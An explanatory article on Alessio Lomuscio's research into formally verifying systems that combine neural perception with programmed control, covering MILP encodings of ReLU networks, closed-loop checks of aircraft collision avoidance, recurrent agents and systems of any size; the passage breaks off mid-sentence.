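# Alessio Lomuscio's work on verifying neural-symbolic and learning-enabled autonomous systems

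## What does Lomuscio try to verify, and why is checking one network not enough?

Alessio Lomuscio is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated property in every case covered, or finding a case where it fails. Engineers have long used such proofs on computer hardware and automatic flight control. Lomuscio and his co-authors apply them to systems that contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than a programmer's instructions. In one line of work, they verify whole systems that use a network for perception and an ordinary program to choose actions. In another, they verify image networks against changes found in real camera images, such as rotation, blur and uneven light.

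### From programmed agents to learned ones

According to the biography in Imperial College London's *Can autonomous machines be trusted?*, Lomuscio studied electronic engineering in Milan, took a PhD at Birmingham in 1999 and joined Imperial in 2006. He is now Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence there and leads the Safe AI Lab.

Lomuscio's earlier work was on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act in a shared environment, each with its own information and choices. He verified these systems using model checking, in which a tool automatically checks whether a model of the system satisfies a logical formula. The formula can express the order of events, what an agent knows, or what a group of agents can bring about. With Hongyang Qu and Franco Raimondi, he built MCMAS, an open-source model checker for such properties. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) extended it to strategy logic,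 a richer language for reasoning about agents' plans. He and his collaborators applied model checking to underwater vehicles, web services and security protocols.

MCMAS can only check agents that are written as programs. In *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, an overview of the Imperial group's research, group member Kouvaros considers this a key limitation of model checking because it excludes agents with neural components. A network that processes camera images also has too many possible inputs for any tool to check one at a time.

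The move to neural systems had two main sources of funding. In 2018 Lomuscio won a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies. Imperial College London's *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* (2018) describes it as a five-year award, renewable for five more. The plan was to start with simple networks and move on to large and recurrent ones (networks that carry information from one step to the next). The group also had a grant from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. In 2021 Lomuscio launched a company, Safe Intelligence, to sell verification tools, and he is its chief technology officer. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, reports a seed round of £4.15 million and lists lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft among the intended uses. Lomuscio therefore has a commercial interest in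 arguing publicly for verification, although he was doing so before the company existed.

### The public case for proof

Lomuscio's argument starts from the opacity of deep learning systems, which "operate like black boxes", as he told Silverman in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*. His example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, even though, he said, the car's sensors had picked her up several seconds earlier. Instead of experiments, he wanted mathematical proof, giving "complete confidence that safety critical systems will perform correctly in all scenarios".

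That phrase is too strong, because a proof covers only a mathematical model of the system and the scenarios written into the property. A later talk summary, in Imperial College London's *I-X Research Presentations*, is more precise. It describes a guarantee that a network meets its specification in a dense neighbourhood of selected inputs. According to the summary, testing covers too little and, in several fields, costs too much. For a landing system, a verifier can cover every brightness in a stated range, which is infinitely many images, while testers can try only some of them. The talk mentions work with Boeing on runway detection and on estimating an aircraft's distance from the centreline.

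Lomuscio also argues, in his abstract in the Tommy Flowers Network's *Data Science* (2021), that the fragility of AI systems and the difficulty of certifying them hold back their deployment. When he received the chair, he called the problem "the question of the decade and next" in AI and computer science, a remark quoted in Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies*. His examples are not limited to vehicles. The notes to his interview on the podcast DataCafé's *Deep Learning Neural Networks* describe proving whether a particular, defined bias exists in a network that decides on loans. Such a proof would not settle whether the network has other biases.

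### A car with a network for eyes and rules for steering

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, a 2020 paper by Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, uses the term "neural-symbolic agent" for an agent that perceives through a neural network and chooses its actions by programmed rules. It gives autonomous vehicles of this design as an example. In a car, the network reads the camera images and the rules pick the steering angle. The network's output, called the percept, might be "left of centre", "centred" or "right of centre".

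The agent runs in a cycle. Its rules allow one or more actions based on the current percept and other stored information, such as the car's current steering angle. When the car acts, its position on the road changes, the camera captures a new view, and the network turns that view into the next percept.

A specification is a precise statement of the property a system is checked for. For the car, it could be that if the car starts anywhere within 30 centimetres of the middle of the lane, it stays in the lane for the next twenty steps. To check this, a verifier has to analyse the network, the rules and the car's motion together, because each turn of the wheel changes the next image. Checking an agent together with its environment over successive steps in this way is called closed-loop verification.

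Most research on verifying neural networks checks a much narrower property, usually local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if its classification of that input stays the same under every change in a stated set. Most often the set contains norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes limited only by their numerical size. For example, if pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the set might contain all changes that move each pixel of an image x by at most ε = 0.1. The network is then locally robust at x if every image x′ within those limits gets the same label as x.

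In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) settled this question for every image in a standard test set of handwritten digits, while also requiring the label to be correct. For one network and ε = 0.1, they found a change that caused an error for 4.38% of the images and proved that no such change existed for the rest. No amount of testing could have provided that proof. The result still leaves two gaps.

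### A robust classifier inside an unsafe car

Even if the car's network is locally robust at every image its makers checked, the rules may turn the wheel too hard. A car slightly left of centre could then swing out of the lane on the right, even though the network labels every view correctly. A series of individually reasonable corrections may also bring the car to an angle from which the road looks unlike any checked image, and the robustness results don't cover that view. If the makers checked only robustness and not whether the labels were correct, the guarantee is weaker still, because the network could give the same wrong label to an image and all its neighbours.

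A car may also stay safe when its network makes mistakes. If the network misreads one frame in fifty, the next frame may correct the error before the car has moved far. Local robustness is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the car's safety. The Uber crash fits this point because, by Lomuscio's account, the car hit the pedestrian even though its sensors had detected her.

Akintunde and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier network verification, which they say studies networks "in isolation and not as part of a closed-loop system". Their test case is two aircraft with a collision-avoidance system, where the danger depends on how both pilots respond over several seconds.

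### Small changes that no camera makes

The other gap is that norm-bounded perturbations are a poor description of most changes a camera on a moving car meets. They let every pixel vary independently of its neighbours, which describes sensor noise fairly well. But when the view shifts, a shadow falls across the road or the lens goes out of focus, many pixels change together, some of them by a lot.

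In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), Durand, Gariel and colleagues, including Kouvaros and Lomuscio, track one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera turns sideways by up to ten degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey. A norm-bounded set containing all those views would have to let that pixel and its neighbours take nearly any value. At a radius of ε = 1, the set contains every possible image, including pictures of different signs, so no useful classifier could give them all the same label.

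A verifier that only bounds the size of pixel changes therefore can't usefully check how a network handles a turned camera. With a small ε, its proof is valid but doesn't cover the turned camera. An ε large enough to cover it also admits many images that no camera would produce, and the proof fails even if the network handles every real view correctly. The alternative is to describe the change by its cause, for instance with one number for the camera's angle. Semantic perturbations are changes described in this way, with a few parameters that have a real-world meaning. Other examples are rotation and blur.

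Closing one gap does not close the other. A proof that the network tolerates a turned camera does not cover the steering rules, and a closed-loop proof is only as reliable as its model of the inputs that reach the network.

### Turning a network into constraints

Much of the group's work on both problems uses a translation that Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) set out formally in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. They ask whether any input in an allowed set can make the network produce an output in a second set, which an engineer fills with the unwanted outputs. This is a reachability question. Local robustness is a special case, in which the inputs are the permitted variations of one image and the unwanted outputs are those where another label scores highest.

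These networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies the ReLU function, y = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weighted sum is a linear constraint, but the ReLU bends at zero, so expressing it with linear constraints also takes whole-number variables. A set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and efficient commercial solvers for MILPs already exist.

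Take one unit whose input x lies between −2 and 3. Add a variable d that may only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ 3d
- y ≤ x + 2(1 − d)

When the unit is off (d = 0), the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0 as well, y must be 0, and y ≥ x then means that x is zero or negative. When the unit is on (d = 1), the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ x. Since y ≥ x as well, y must equal x, and y ≥ 0 then means that x is zero or positive. A false pair such as x = −1, y = 0.5 violates the constraints for either value of d, because d = 0 requires y ≤ 0 and d = 1 requires y ≤ −1. The four constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU.

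Tjeng and colleagues use this version, with separate lower and upper limits (here −2 and 3). Lomuscio and Maganti used a single large constant M in both places, and their binary variable is reversed, with 1 meaning that the unit is off. Both encodings are exact, but tight limits make the problem easier to solve. If the limits show that x can never be negative, or never positive, the unit needs no binary variable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits as if the input could be any image, instead of one within ε of the original, the average time to solve the final program rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds.

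Such constraints for every unit, together with those that describe the input and output sets, form a single program. Lomuscio and Maganti prove that this program has a solution exactly when the network can produce an unwanted output from the inputs covered. Any solution includes the input that causes that output, so an engineer can run the network on it to confirm the fault. If there is no solution, the network never produces an unwanted output from those inputs.

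### Sound, complete, and what each costs

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query it covers, given enough time. The MILP translation is both in theory, but on a computer, small rounding errors may lead a solver to report a reachable output as unreachable, which would make the method unsound. Lomuscio and Maganti address this by allowing a little slack between layers and accepting a solution if its total slack is below a tolerance, normally one millionth.

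Complete verification can require a lot of computation. With n undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. In Lomuscio and Maganti's experiments, a query with about 40 binary variables took a few hundredths of a second. The slowest query, about a controller for a swinging two-link arm, had 192 binary variables and took 47 seconds. A query about a text classifier had 526 but took 40 seconds, so the number of variables alone does not determine the time.

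One way to save time is to let d take any value between 0 and 1. In the example above, y can then be as high as 1.2 when x = 0 (with d = 0.4), although the true output is 0. The result is an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every possible value and perhaps some impossible ones. If this set contains no unwanted values, the property holds, so the method is still sound. But it is incomplete, because an unwanted value in the set may be an impossible one, which leaves the query undecided.

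Soundness is also harder to guarantee for very large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, by Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, presents a method for networks as large as ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers. The method is provably sound only under stated conditions. Outside them, its search could in theory miss the worst case and wrongly report that a network is robust. The paper reports no such error on a large set of benchmarks, which is good evidence but not proof.

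In the 2017 paper, Lomuscio and Maganti also trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right, then used a solver to check four queries about it. For three of them, the solver proved that the network strongly preferred the sensible push throughout the region checked. For the fourth, it found a counterexample in under a second. The cart was near the left end of its track and still moving left, the pole was almost upright, and the network pushed the wrong way. All four queries concern a single push. Checking whether the pole eventually falls or the cart runs off the track requires constraints that also describe how the cart and pole move after each push.

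## How can a neural perception unit and a symbolic controller be verified together?

A verifier that follows Lomuscio and Maganti's cart and pole beyond a single push needs a new copy of the network's constraints for every step, linked by constraints for the motion. Lomuscio's group built its first closed-loop models this way. In a 2018 model, a network picks every action and the environment can respond in only one way, so each starting state has a single future. A 2019 model used recurrent networks. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) lets the environment respond in several ways, so the possible futures branch.

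### Why the group checks a fixed number of steps

An engineer would most like to know whether a system ever reaches a given state. Akintunde and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind.

Their proof builds an agent and environment that simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The environment's state consists of four numbers: one for the machine's current state, one for the symbol under its head, and two whose decimal digits store the tape to the left and right of the head. If the cells to the left hold a 1 and then a 2, the left-hand number is 0.12. When the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the environment adds 2 to that number and divides by ten, which gives 0.212. The model allows arithmetic of this kind. A verifier that could always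 determine whether such a system eventually reaches a chosen state could therefore determine whether any computer program eventually halts, which no algorithm can do.

The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, which no real controller stores. It rules out a general algorithm for the mathematical model, but someone may still find a proof that covers every time step for a particular aircraft. The group chose to check bounded specifications, which concern only a fixed number of time steps. A MILP can express any such query exactly. Bounded checks suit a search for faults that appear soon after the start, but a proof for five steps does not show that the property holds at the sixth.

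### The parts of a neural interpreted system

In these earlier models the network was the whole agent. The 2020 paper by Akintunde and colleagues separates perception from choice. It introduces the neural interpreted system, a model made up of an environment and a fixed number of neural-symbolic agents. Each agent has five parts:

- a local state, which combines a private state (a car's steering angle, for example) with the current percept
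- an observation network, which computes a new percept from the local state and the state of the environment
- a finite set of actions
- a protocol, which lists the actions that the agent may take in each local state
- a transition rule, which computes the next private state from the local state and everyone's actions

The environment has a state, actions and rules of its own, but no network.

Suppose a car's wheel is straight and its percept is "left of centre". The protocol might permit a turn of two or four degrees to the right, and the car takes the smaller one. All agents and the environment act at the same moment. The steering angle in the car's private state changes to two degrees, and the environment updates the car's position on the road. The network then takes the new position, the new steering angle and the old percept as input and produces the next percept, perhaps "centred".

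The transition rules have to be piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of straight pieces, as the ReLU does. Real cars turn in curves, but Akintunde and colleagues point out that a piecewise-linear function can approximate a curved one as closely as needed. The proof then applies to the approximation, and someone still has to show that the remaining error is harmless.

Later work relaxes other limits of the model. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) allows any number of agents, and *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, allows agents to have memory.

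### What an agent can ensure, and what it cannot prevent

A protocol may permit several actions, so whether two aircraft will be safe can depend on what their pilots choose. Akintunde and colleagues therefore write their specifications in a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, a language for describing what agents can achieve. One of its two main operators is for properties that a group of agents can bring about at step k, whatever everyone else does. The other is for properties that a group cannot prevent at step k, meaning that for every choice the group makes, the others have a reply that leads to the property.

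The difference is who must commit first. For example, suppose the ownship (the aircraft under study) and the intruder (the other aircraft) are at the same height. Each must climb or descend, and they stay dangerously close if both do the same. If the ownship commits first, the intruder can copy it, so the ownship cannot ensure safety. If the ownship can respond to the intruder's choice, it can do the opposite, so the intruder cannot prevent safety.

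### One program or many

The group's tool, VENMAS, checks a property by searching for a counterexample, an initial state where the property fails. For example, the property that the ownship can ensure safety at the next step fails at a state if, whatever the ownship does, the intruder can respond in a way that leads to danger.

The MILP encodes "every action" and "has a reply" differently. For the ownship's actions, it contains one copy of the next state per action, and all the copies must be dangerous. For the intruder's replies, it uses binary variables to select one. With two replies, d₁ + d₂ = 1, and the constraints for the first reply apply only when d₁ = 1. Each set of constraints covers the protocols, aircraft motion and the ReLU encoding of the networks. For a longer run, VENMAS repeats the construction from every copy of the next state. As with a single network, the property holds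 if the MILP has no solution, and any solution contains a counterexample.

Akintunde and colleagues call this single program the monolithic encoding, and it grows fast. With two pilots and two actions each, a five-step query has 31 states to branch from (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and four joint actions at each, so it contains 124 transitions, each with networks for both aircraft.

In their compositional encoding, VENMAS writes a separate MILP for each complete plan of the intruder's replies, instead of letting the solver select the replies. These programs are simpler, several processors can work on them at once, and the search ends as soon as one has a solution. To prove that the property holds, however, VENMAS has to show that none of them has a solution. By the paper's definition, with two actions per pilot, there are 4 programs for one step, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and more than a billion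 for four.

Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The proof uses logical formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate. They also prove an upper bound of coNEXPTIME, because if a property is false, a computer that guesses the right values for the integer variables can confirm the counterexample in exponential time. The paper leaves open whether a false property always has a counterexample that takes little space to write down. If it does, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

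### Two aircraft with nine networks each

The group tested VENMAS on VerticalCAS, a prototype collision-avoidance system that gives a pilot one of nine advisories every second. The advisories include "clear of conflict", "do not climb" and an order to climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more. In the 2020 study both aircraft had the system and could climb and descend, whereas in the group's earlier study only the ownship had it and the intruder flew level.

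Each aircraft has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes four inputs: the intruder's height relative to the ownship (h), the two aircraft's climb rates, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. It has seven hidden layers of 45 nodes and scores the nine possible advisories. The one with the highest score becomes the next advisory.

In the neural interpreted system, each pilot is an agent whose private state is the aircraft's climb rate and whose percept is the latest advisory. A pilot keeps a climb rate that already complies with the advisory, and otherwise accelerates up or down. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) lists two accelerations for each advisory in this scenario, such as −7.33 and −9.33 feet per second squared for "do not climb".

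A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The study checks the vertical distance only, and counts a state as safe if h is above 100 or below −100. After one second the new height difference is

h′ = h − (v_own − v_int) − ½(a_own − a_int),

where v stands for climb rate and a for acceleration. Take h = 50 feet, with the ownship descending at 5 feet per second and the intruder climbing at 5. The last advisory to both was "clear of conflict", which any climb rate satisfies, so neither pilot accelerates. Then h′ = 50 − (−5 − 5) = 60 feet, and the aircraft are still inside the 100-foot danger zone.

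The networks did not affect that result, because they produce their first new advisories at the end of that second. They cannot make the next second safe either. The strongest acceleration in the model is 11.7 feet per second squared, and even if both pilots used it in opposite directions, h would reach only 60 + 10 + 11.7 = 81.7 feet. The third step is the first at which the networks' advice can determine whether the aircraft are safe.

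### How far the solver got

Akintunde and colleagues checked two properties for one to five steps. The first is that the ownship can ensure safety at step k, and the second is that the intruder cannot prevent it. They used four ranges of initial heights, centred on −30, 10, 50 and 90 feet. The table gives the times in seconds for the first property, with the monolithic encoding first in each cell and the compositional encoding, run in parallel, second. A dash means that VENMAS returned no answer within one hour.

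| Steps | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.53 / 1.67 | 4.17 / 4.07 | 0.16 / 13.63 | 0.16 / 13.88 |
| 3 | 303.35 / 104.29 | 994.45 / – | 0.67 / – | 0.85 / – |
| 4 | – / – | – / – | 3.20 / – | 3.40 / – |
| 5 | – / – | – / – | 9.63 / – | 9.22 / – |

The monolithic encoding solved all five steps in under ten seconds each from starting heights of 50 and 90 feet, but got no further than three steps from −30 and 10 feet. A small change in starting height can therefore increase the time a query takes from a second to more than an hour.

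Akintunde and colleagues suggest that one program with tight limits is quicker to rule out than many programs, and that the compositional encoding benefits when it can stop at the first solution. They consider the compositional encoding more efficient at −30 and 10 feet. The timings only partly support this. At 10 feet and three steps, the monolithic encoding settled the first property in about 17 minutes, while the compositional encoding ran out of time.

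The number of programs explains much of the pattern. For the second property, the paper's definition gives 128 programs at three steps instead of 16,384, and the parallel runs finished at all four heights in 55 to 565 seconds. At four steps it gives 32,768 programs, and every compositional run timed out.

The 2021 study by Akintunde and colleagues went further with an easier case that had one active aircraft and smaller networks, with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 nodes. The monolithic encoding resolved ten-step queries for eleven of twelve initial descent rates, seven of them in under three seconds. The slow queries probably started close to the border between safe and unsafe initial states.

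One of its counterexamples shows what a closed-loop check can find. The ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 22.5 feet per second. The network issues a climb advisory in each of the next three seconds, and the pilot obeys each time with the gentlest acceleration allowed. Although every advisory is in the right direction, the aircraft cannot stop its descent in time, and after three seconds it is 97.7 feet above the intruder, inside the danger zone.

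### What a proof about these aircraft covers

A VENMAS proof covers every height in the initial range and every output the networks can produce along the way. But that range spans only four feet, and all the other values are fixed: one descent rate, one climb rate, 25 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and "clear of conflict" as the last advisory to both. A proof for an ownship descending at 5 feet per second therefore does not cover one descending at 6.

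The time limit matters more, because a five-step run ends 20 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. No near miss has happened by then, even if an aircraft is in the 100-foot zone, and an aircraft outside the zone may still have one later. Reaching the loss of separation would take about 25 steps, but VENMAS could not complete four at two of the four heights. In 2023, Kouvaros still called scalability the main challenge.

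The networks also receive exact values for height, speed and time rather than camera images, and the model has no sensor error. The architecture is the same as in the car with a camera, but the study does not test the hardest part of that car, the step from pixels to percept. Kouvaros lists robustness to semantic perturbations among the properties that verification of such systems must still account for.

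The model also simplifies the pilots, who always follow the advisory and have at most two accelerations to choose from each second. A real pilot may pick a value between the two, react late or ignore the advice, and the proof covers none of these cases.

The claim that "the ownship can ensure safety" is also weaker than it sounds, because the paper uses non-uniform strategies, which let an agent act differently in two situations that look the same to it. The modelled pilot knows the aircraft's climb rate and the latest advisory, but not the intruder's height. A proof therefore shows that a good choice exists in each situation, but not that the pilot could identify it from the information in the cockpit.

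Rounding errors in the solver are also a concern here, though a smaller one. VENMAS uses the commercial solver Gurobi with its default tolerance of one millionth, so a result very close to the 100-foot border is worth checking separately.

### Adding probabilities

A neural interpreted system describes what agents may do but not how likely they are to do it. A team led from Oxford developed a separate model that includes probabilities, the neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game. Its agents also get percepts from a neural network and simultaneously choose from a list of permitted actions, but their local states change with stated probabilities.

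*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studies games between two sides with opposite goals. In its example, two cars look for parking spaces, and a neural network maps each position to one of 16 grid cells. The game has no time limit, but later rewards count for less. The method approximates the game's value by dividing the continuous environment into finitely many regions, and it assumes that both sides can see the full state.

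The team returned to the two aircraft in a second paper, *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022), which gives each pilot a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4. Trust tends to rise when the pilot follows the advisory and to fall when the pilot doesn't. When the team rewarded trust and low fuel use as well as separation, the best strategy in one four-second encounter was for the ownship to disregard an advisory, which lowered its pilot's trust from 4 to 3 with probability 0.9. A neural interpreted system can represent this fall in trust as a possibility but cannot express its probability.

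Yan and colleagues start from one exact state and list every state that the game can reach from it, running the networks at each one. This method does not encode the networks as constraints, so they can be of any type. But the result holds only for a single starting height, while VENMAS covers a whole interval. The number of states also grows quickly. With uncertainty about both pilots' trust, an encounter had 251 states when it began two seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and 36,639 when it began four seconds before. Building the larger model took 25 minutes.

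The second paper gives each pilot a goal and looks for equilibria, in which neither pilot gains by changing strategy alone. These strategies brought the aircraft out of the danger zone sooner than strategies that treat the other pilot as an opponent. Akintunde and colleagues' first property also treats the intruder as an opponent. This is pessimistic, since both pilots want to avoid a collision, but if VENMAS proves the property, the ownship can reach safety whichever permitted action the intruder takes. An equilibrium gives that assurance only if the other pilot follows the equilibrium strategy.

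## Can longer runs, memory, larger groups and probabilistic reasoning be verified?

VENMAS checks a known number of agents for a fixed number of steps. Its networks carry no learned memory between steps, and its programmed rules choose actions but do not calculate with uncertain percepts. Each later paper removes one or two of these restrictions but adds new ones.

### Agents whose networks remember

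A feed-forward network computes its output only from the current input, so a car that uses one has no record of a cyclist who disappears behind a van. A recurrent network can keep track of the cyclist because it passes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next.

Hosseini and colleagues model agents controlled by recurrent networks. At each step, an agent observes part of the environment, and its network maps the observation o and hidden state h to an action a and a new hidden state h′, so r(o, h) = (a, h′). The environment then moves to any one of several possible next states, which allows for effects such as wind. As in a neural interpreted system, every function must be piecewise linear.

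In this model, the network selects the action itself, without a separate protocol between percept and action, so the agents in the experiments are neural but not neural-symbolic.

The specification language also changes. Linear temporal logic uses operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to describe single runs. A system satisfies a formula if every possible run does. The logic can express "the aircraft always stay apart", but not "the ownship can ensure that they stay apart".

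### Fast bounds and exact constraints

For a fixed number of steps, Hosseini and colleagues combine two methods, which they illustrate with a small recurrent network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and an output z that starts at 0:

z_new = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z_old )

Suppose z must not exceed 2. Bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and passes them through the network step by step. The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. This proves the property at step two but leaves step three undecided.

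In fact, z is always 0. The first inner term reaches 1 only when x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, and then the second is also 1. Bound propagation loses this connection between the terms. A MILP preserves it because both terms use the same x₁ and x₂, but it needs a binary variable for every undecided ReLU at every step.

Adaptive splitting first tries bound propagation, which is quick. If that fails, the tool builds an exact MILP, made smaller by fixing every ReLU whose state the bounds have determined. For example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second inner ReLU is always on and needs no binary variable.

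### Proofs with no time limit

Unbounded properties of these systems are undecidable in general, as they are for the group's earlier models. Hosseini and colleagues therefore search for finite evidence that settles a particular case, and their tool may return "unknown".

Checking short runs is sometimes enough to settle a question about longer ones. If every run reaches the target within ten steps, every run eventually reaches it, and if one run leaves the safe region at step four, the system is not always safe.

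To refute "eventually", the tool looks for a run that returns to exactly the same environment state and hidden state without having reached the target, because the system can then repeat that loop forever. However, the printed algorithm can report a loop that doesn't exist, because it reports one whenever some state is reachable at two different steps, even if two different runs reach it. For example, a system might start anywhere between 5 and 6 and subtract 1 at each step until it falls below zero. The value 5 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the algorithm would report a loop, although every run falls below zero. A correct search has to require that a single run visits the state twice.

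To prove that a system always stays safe, the tool looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave. The proof succeeds if every state in the set is safe. For example, suppose a value starts between 0 and 1 and halves at each step. After one step it lies between 0 and 0.5, which is inside the original range, so no later step can take it outside that range. Checking one step is therefore enough to prove that the value never exceeds 1.

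The tool can build such a set by growing it from the starting states until another step adds no new states. It can also begin with every state in the model and work out where the system could be after, say, two steps. If all those states are safe, the state at step 100 is safe too, because it comes two steps after the state at step 98. Only the first few steps then need a separate check.

Some systems will defeat both searches. When a search succeeds, though, the proof is as valid as a bounded one.

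### How the methods did on simulated tasks

Hosseini and colleagues trained recurrent networks on three single-agent tasks from Gymnasium and one multi-agent task from PettingZoo, two libraries of simulated environments. They limited each query to 10,000 seconds.

The clearest results are for a lunar lander in wind, whose network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The bounded property being verified is that the craft's tilt is below a limit at step t. The table gives the verification times in seconds for a limit of 6 degrees, and a dash marks a timeout.

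| Steps | 2019 method | MILP alone (2023) | MILP with bounds and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 10 | – | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The paper claims a speed-up of around an order of magnitude over MILP alone for longer runs, but its times at ten steps give a factor of 3.5 to 4 across the three tilt limits. The speed-up is much larger in the first steps, where bound propagation resolves the query without a MILP.

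Hosseini and colleagues test "always" on a cart that has to keep a pole within a given angle while staying within one unit of the centre. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they report proofs for limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees, each in under 12 seconds. A network with one layer of 16 units failed all four within two steps. With one layer of 32 units, they report a proof at 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds, but the searches at 6 and 18 degrees timed out.

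These results are hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. If the pole never passes 4.5 degrees, it also never passes 18. The invariant found for the 32-unit network does not depend on the angle limit, so the other searches should have ended at the same depth. Three of the proofs for the two-layer network also require every state in the model to be safe, although the cart's stated range extends to 4.8 units from the centre. The printed formula limits the pole's tilt in only one direction. The code may well differ from the description, but the reported proofs are weak evidence until someone explains the mismatch.

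Verifying "eventually" properties required more computation. The task was to swing a pendulum upright, and the tool searched up to 20 steps ahead. Bound propagation alone settled none of the queries. For a network with a single layer of 20 units, the queries took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds, and with two layers of 10 units, three of the four timed out.

In the multi-agent task, two or four agents move towards landmarks, each controlled by two recurrent layers of 8 units. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, both over a bounded number of steps. They report that one property holds and the other fails. The printed formulas seem to be swapped, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the second property, so the second must be the one that holds. Verification time grew almost exponentially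 with the number of steps, up to nine.

The cart, pendulum and lander move according to nonlinear functions, which the tool approximates with linear pieces. This approximation matters more in an unbounded proof than in a short one, because small errors at each step can build up over an unlimited number of steps.

### Any number of agents

A proof about a group of four robots does not cover the group if a fifth joins. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, covers groups of every size at once. Lomuscio is not an author, but the paper extends the neural interpreted system that he helped to develop.

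All the agents are copies of one template. Each can see which actions the group has just performed, but not who performed them or how many did. One abstract agent can therefore replace any number of agents, recording only which local states have at least one agent in them. If some agents have 1 health point and the rest have 4, the abstract agent's state is {1, 4}, regardless of the group's size.

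Suppose a property mentions two agents. The verifier models those two individually and uses the abstract agent to represent all the others. If the property must hold in every run, checking this abstract system and the ordinary system of exactly two agents is enough. If the property only has to hold in some run, the abstract system may include runs that a small group cannot carry out. The verifier then finds the smallest group that can match the abstract system for the required number of steps, and checks every group size up to that one. VENMAS can handle each of these checks.

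The test case is a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. An agent with no points left dies. A network with two hidden layers of four units takes the agent's health as input and outputs whether it volunteers. A volunteer may then either guard or rest.

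Two agents can last two steps by taking turns guarding. Their health goes from (3, 3) to (1, 4) and then (2, 2), after which whichever one guards will die. Three agents can go from (3, 3, 3) to (1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 4), (3, 3, 2), (1, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 4), so all of them survive five steps if the network volunteers at 3 and 4 points. This matches VENMAS's results for three, four and five steps, where a run in which two agents survive exists in every group of three or more, but not in a group of two.

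That result concerns only what is possible. The stronger property, that at least two agents survive in every run, fails after a single step because all the volunteers may choose to rest. The method also requires agents to be identical and unable to count one another's actions, and it handles only bounded properties. It would not suit cars whose rules depend on how many others are braking.

### Rules that calculate with probabilities

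In the systems described so far, the rules treat a percept, such as the car being "left of centre", as either true or false. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), which Lomuscio co-authored, studies systems in which the network instead gives each symbol a probability, and the symbolic part calculates the probability that a logical rule holds.

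Take the rule "if there is a red light, brake", and let r and b be the network's probabilities for "red light" and "brake". The rule fails only when there is a red light and no braking. If the two symbols are treated as independent, it holds with probability

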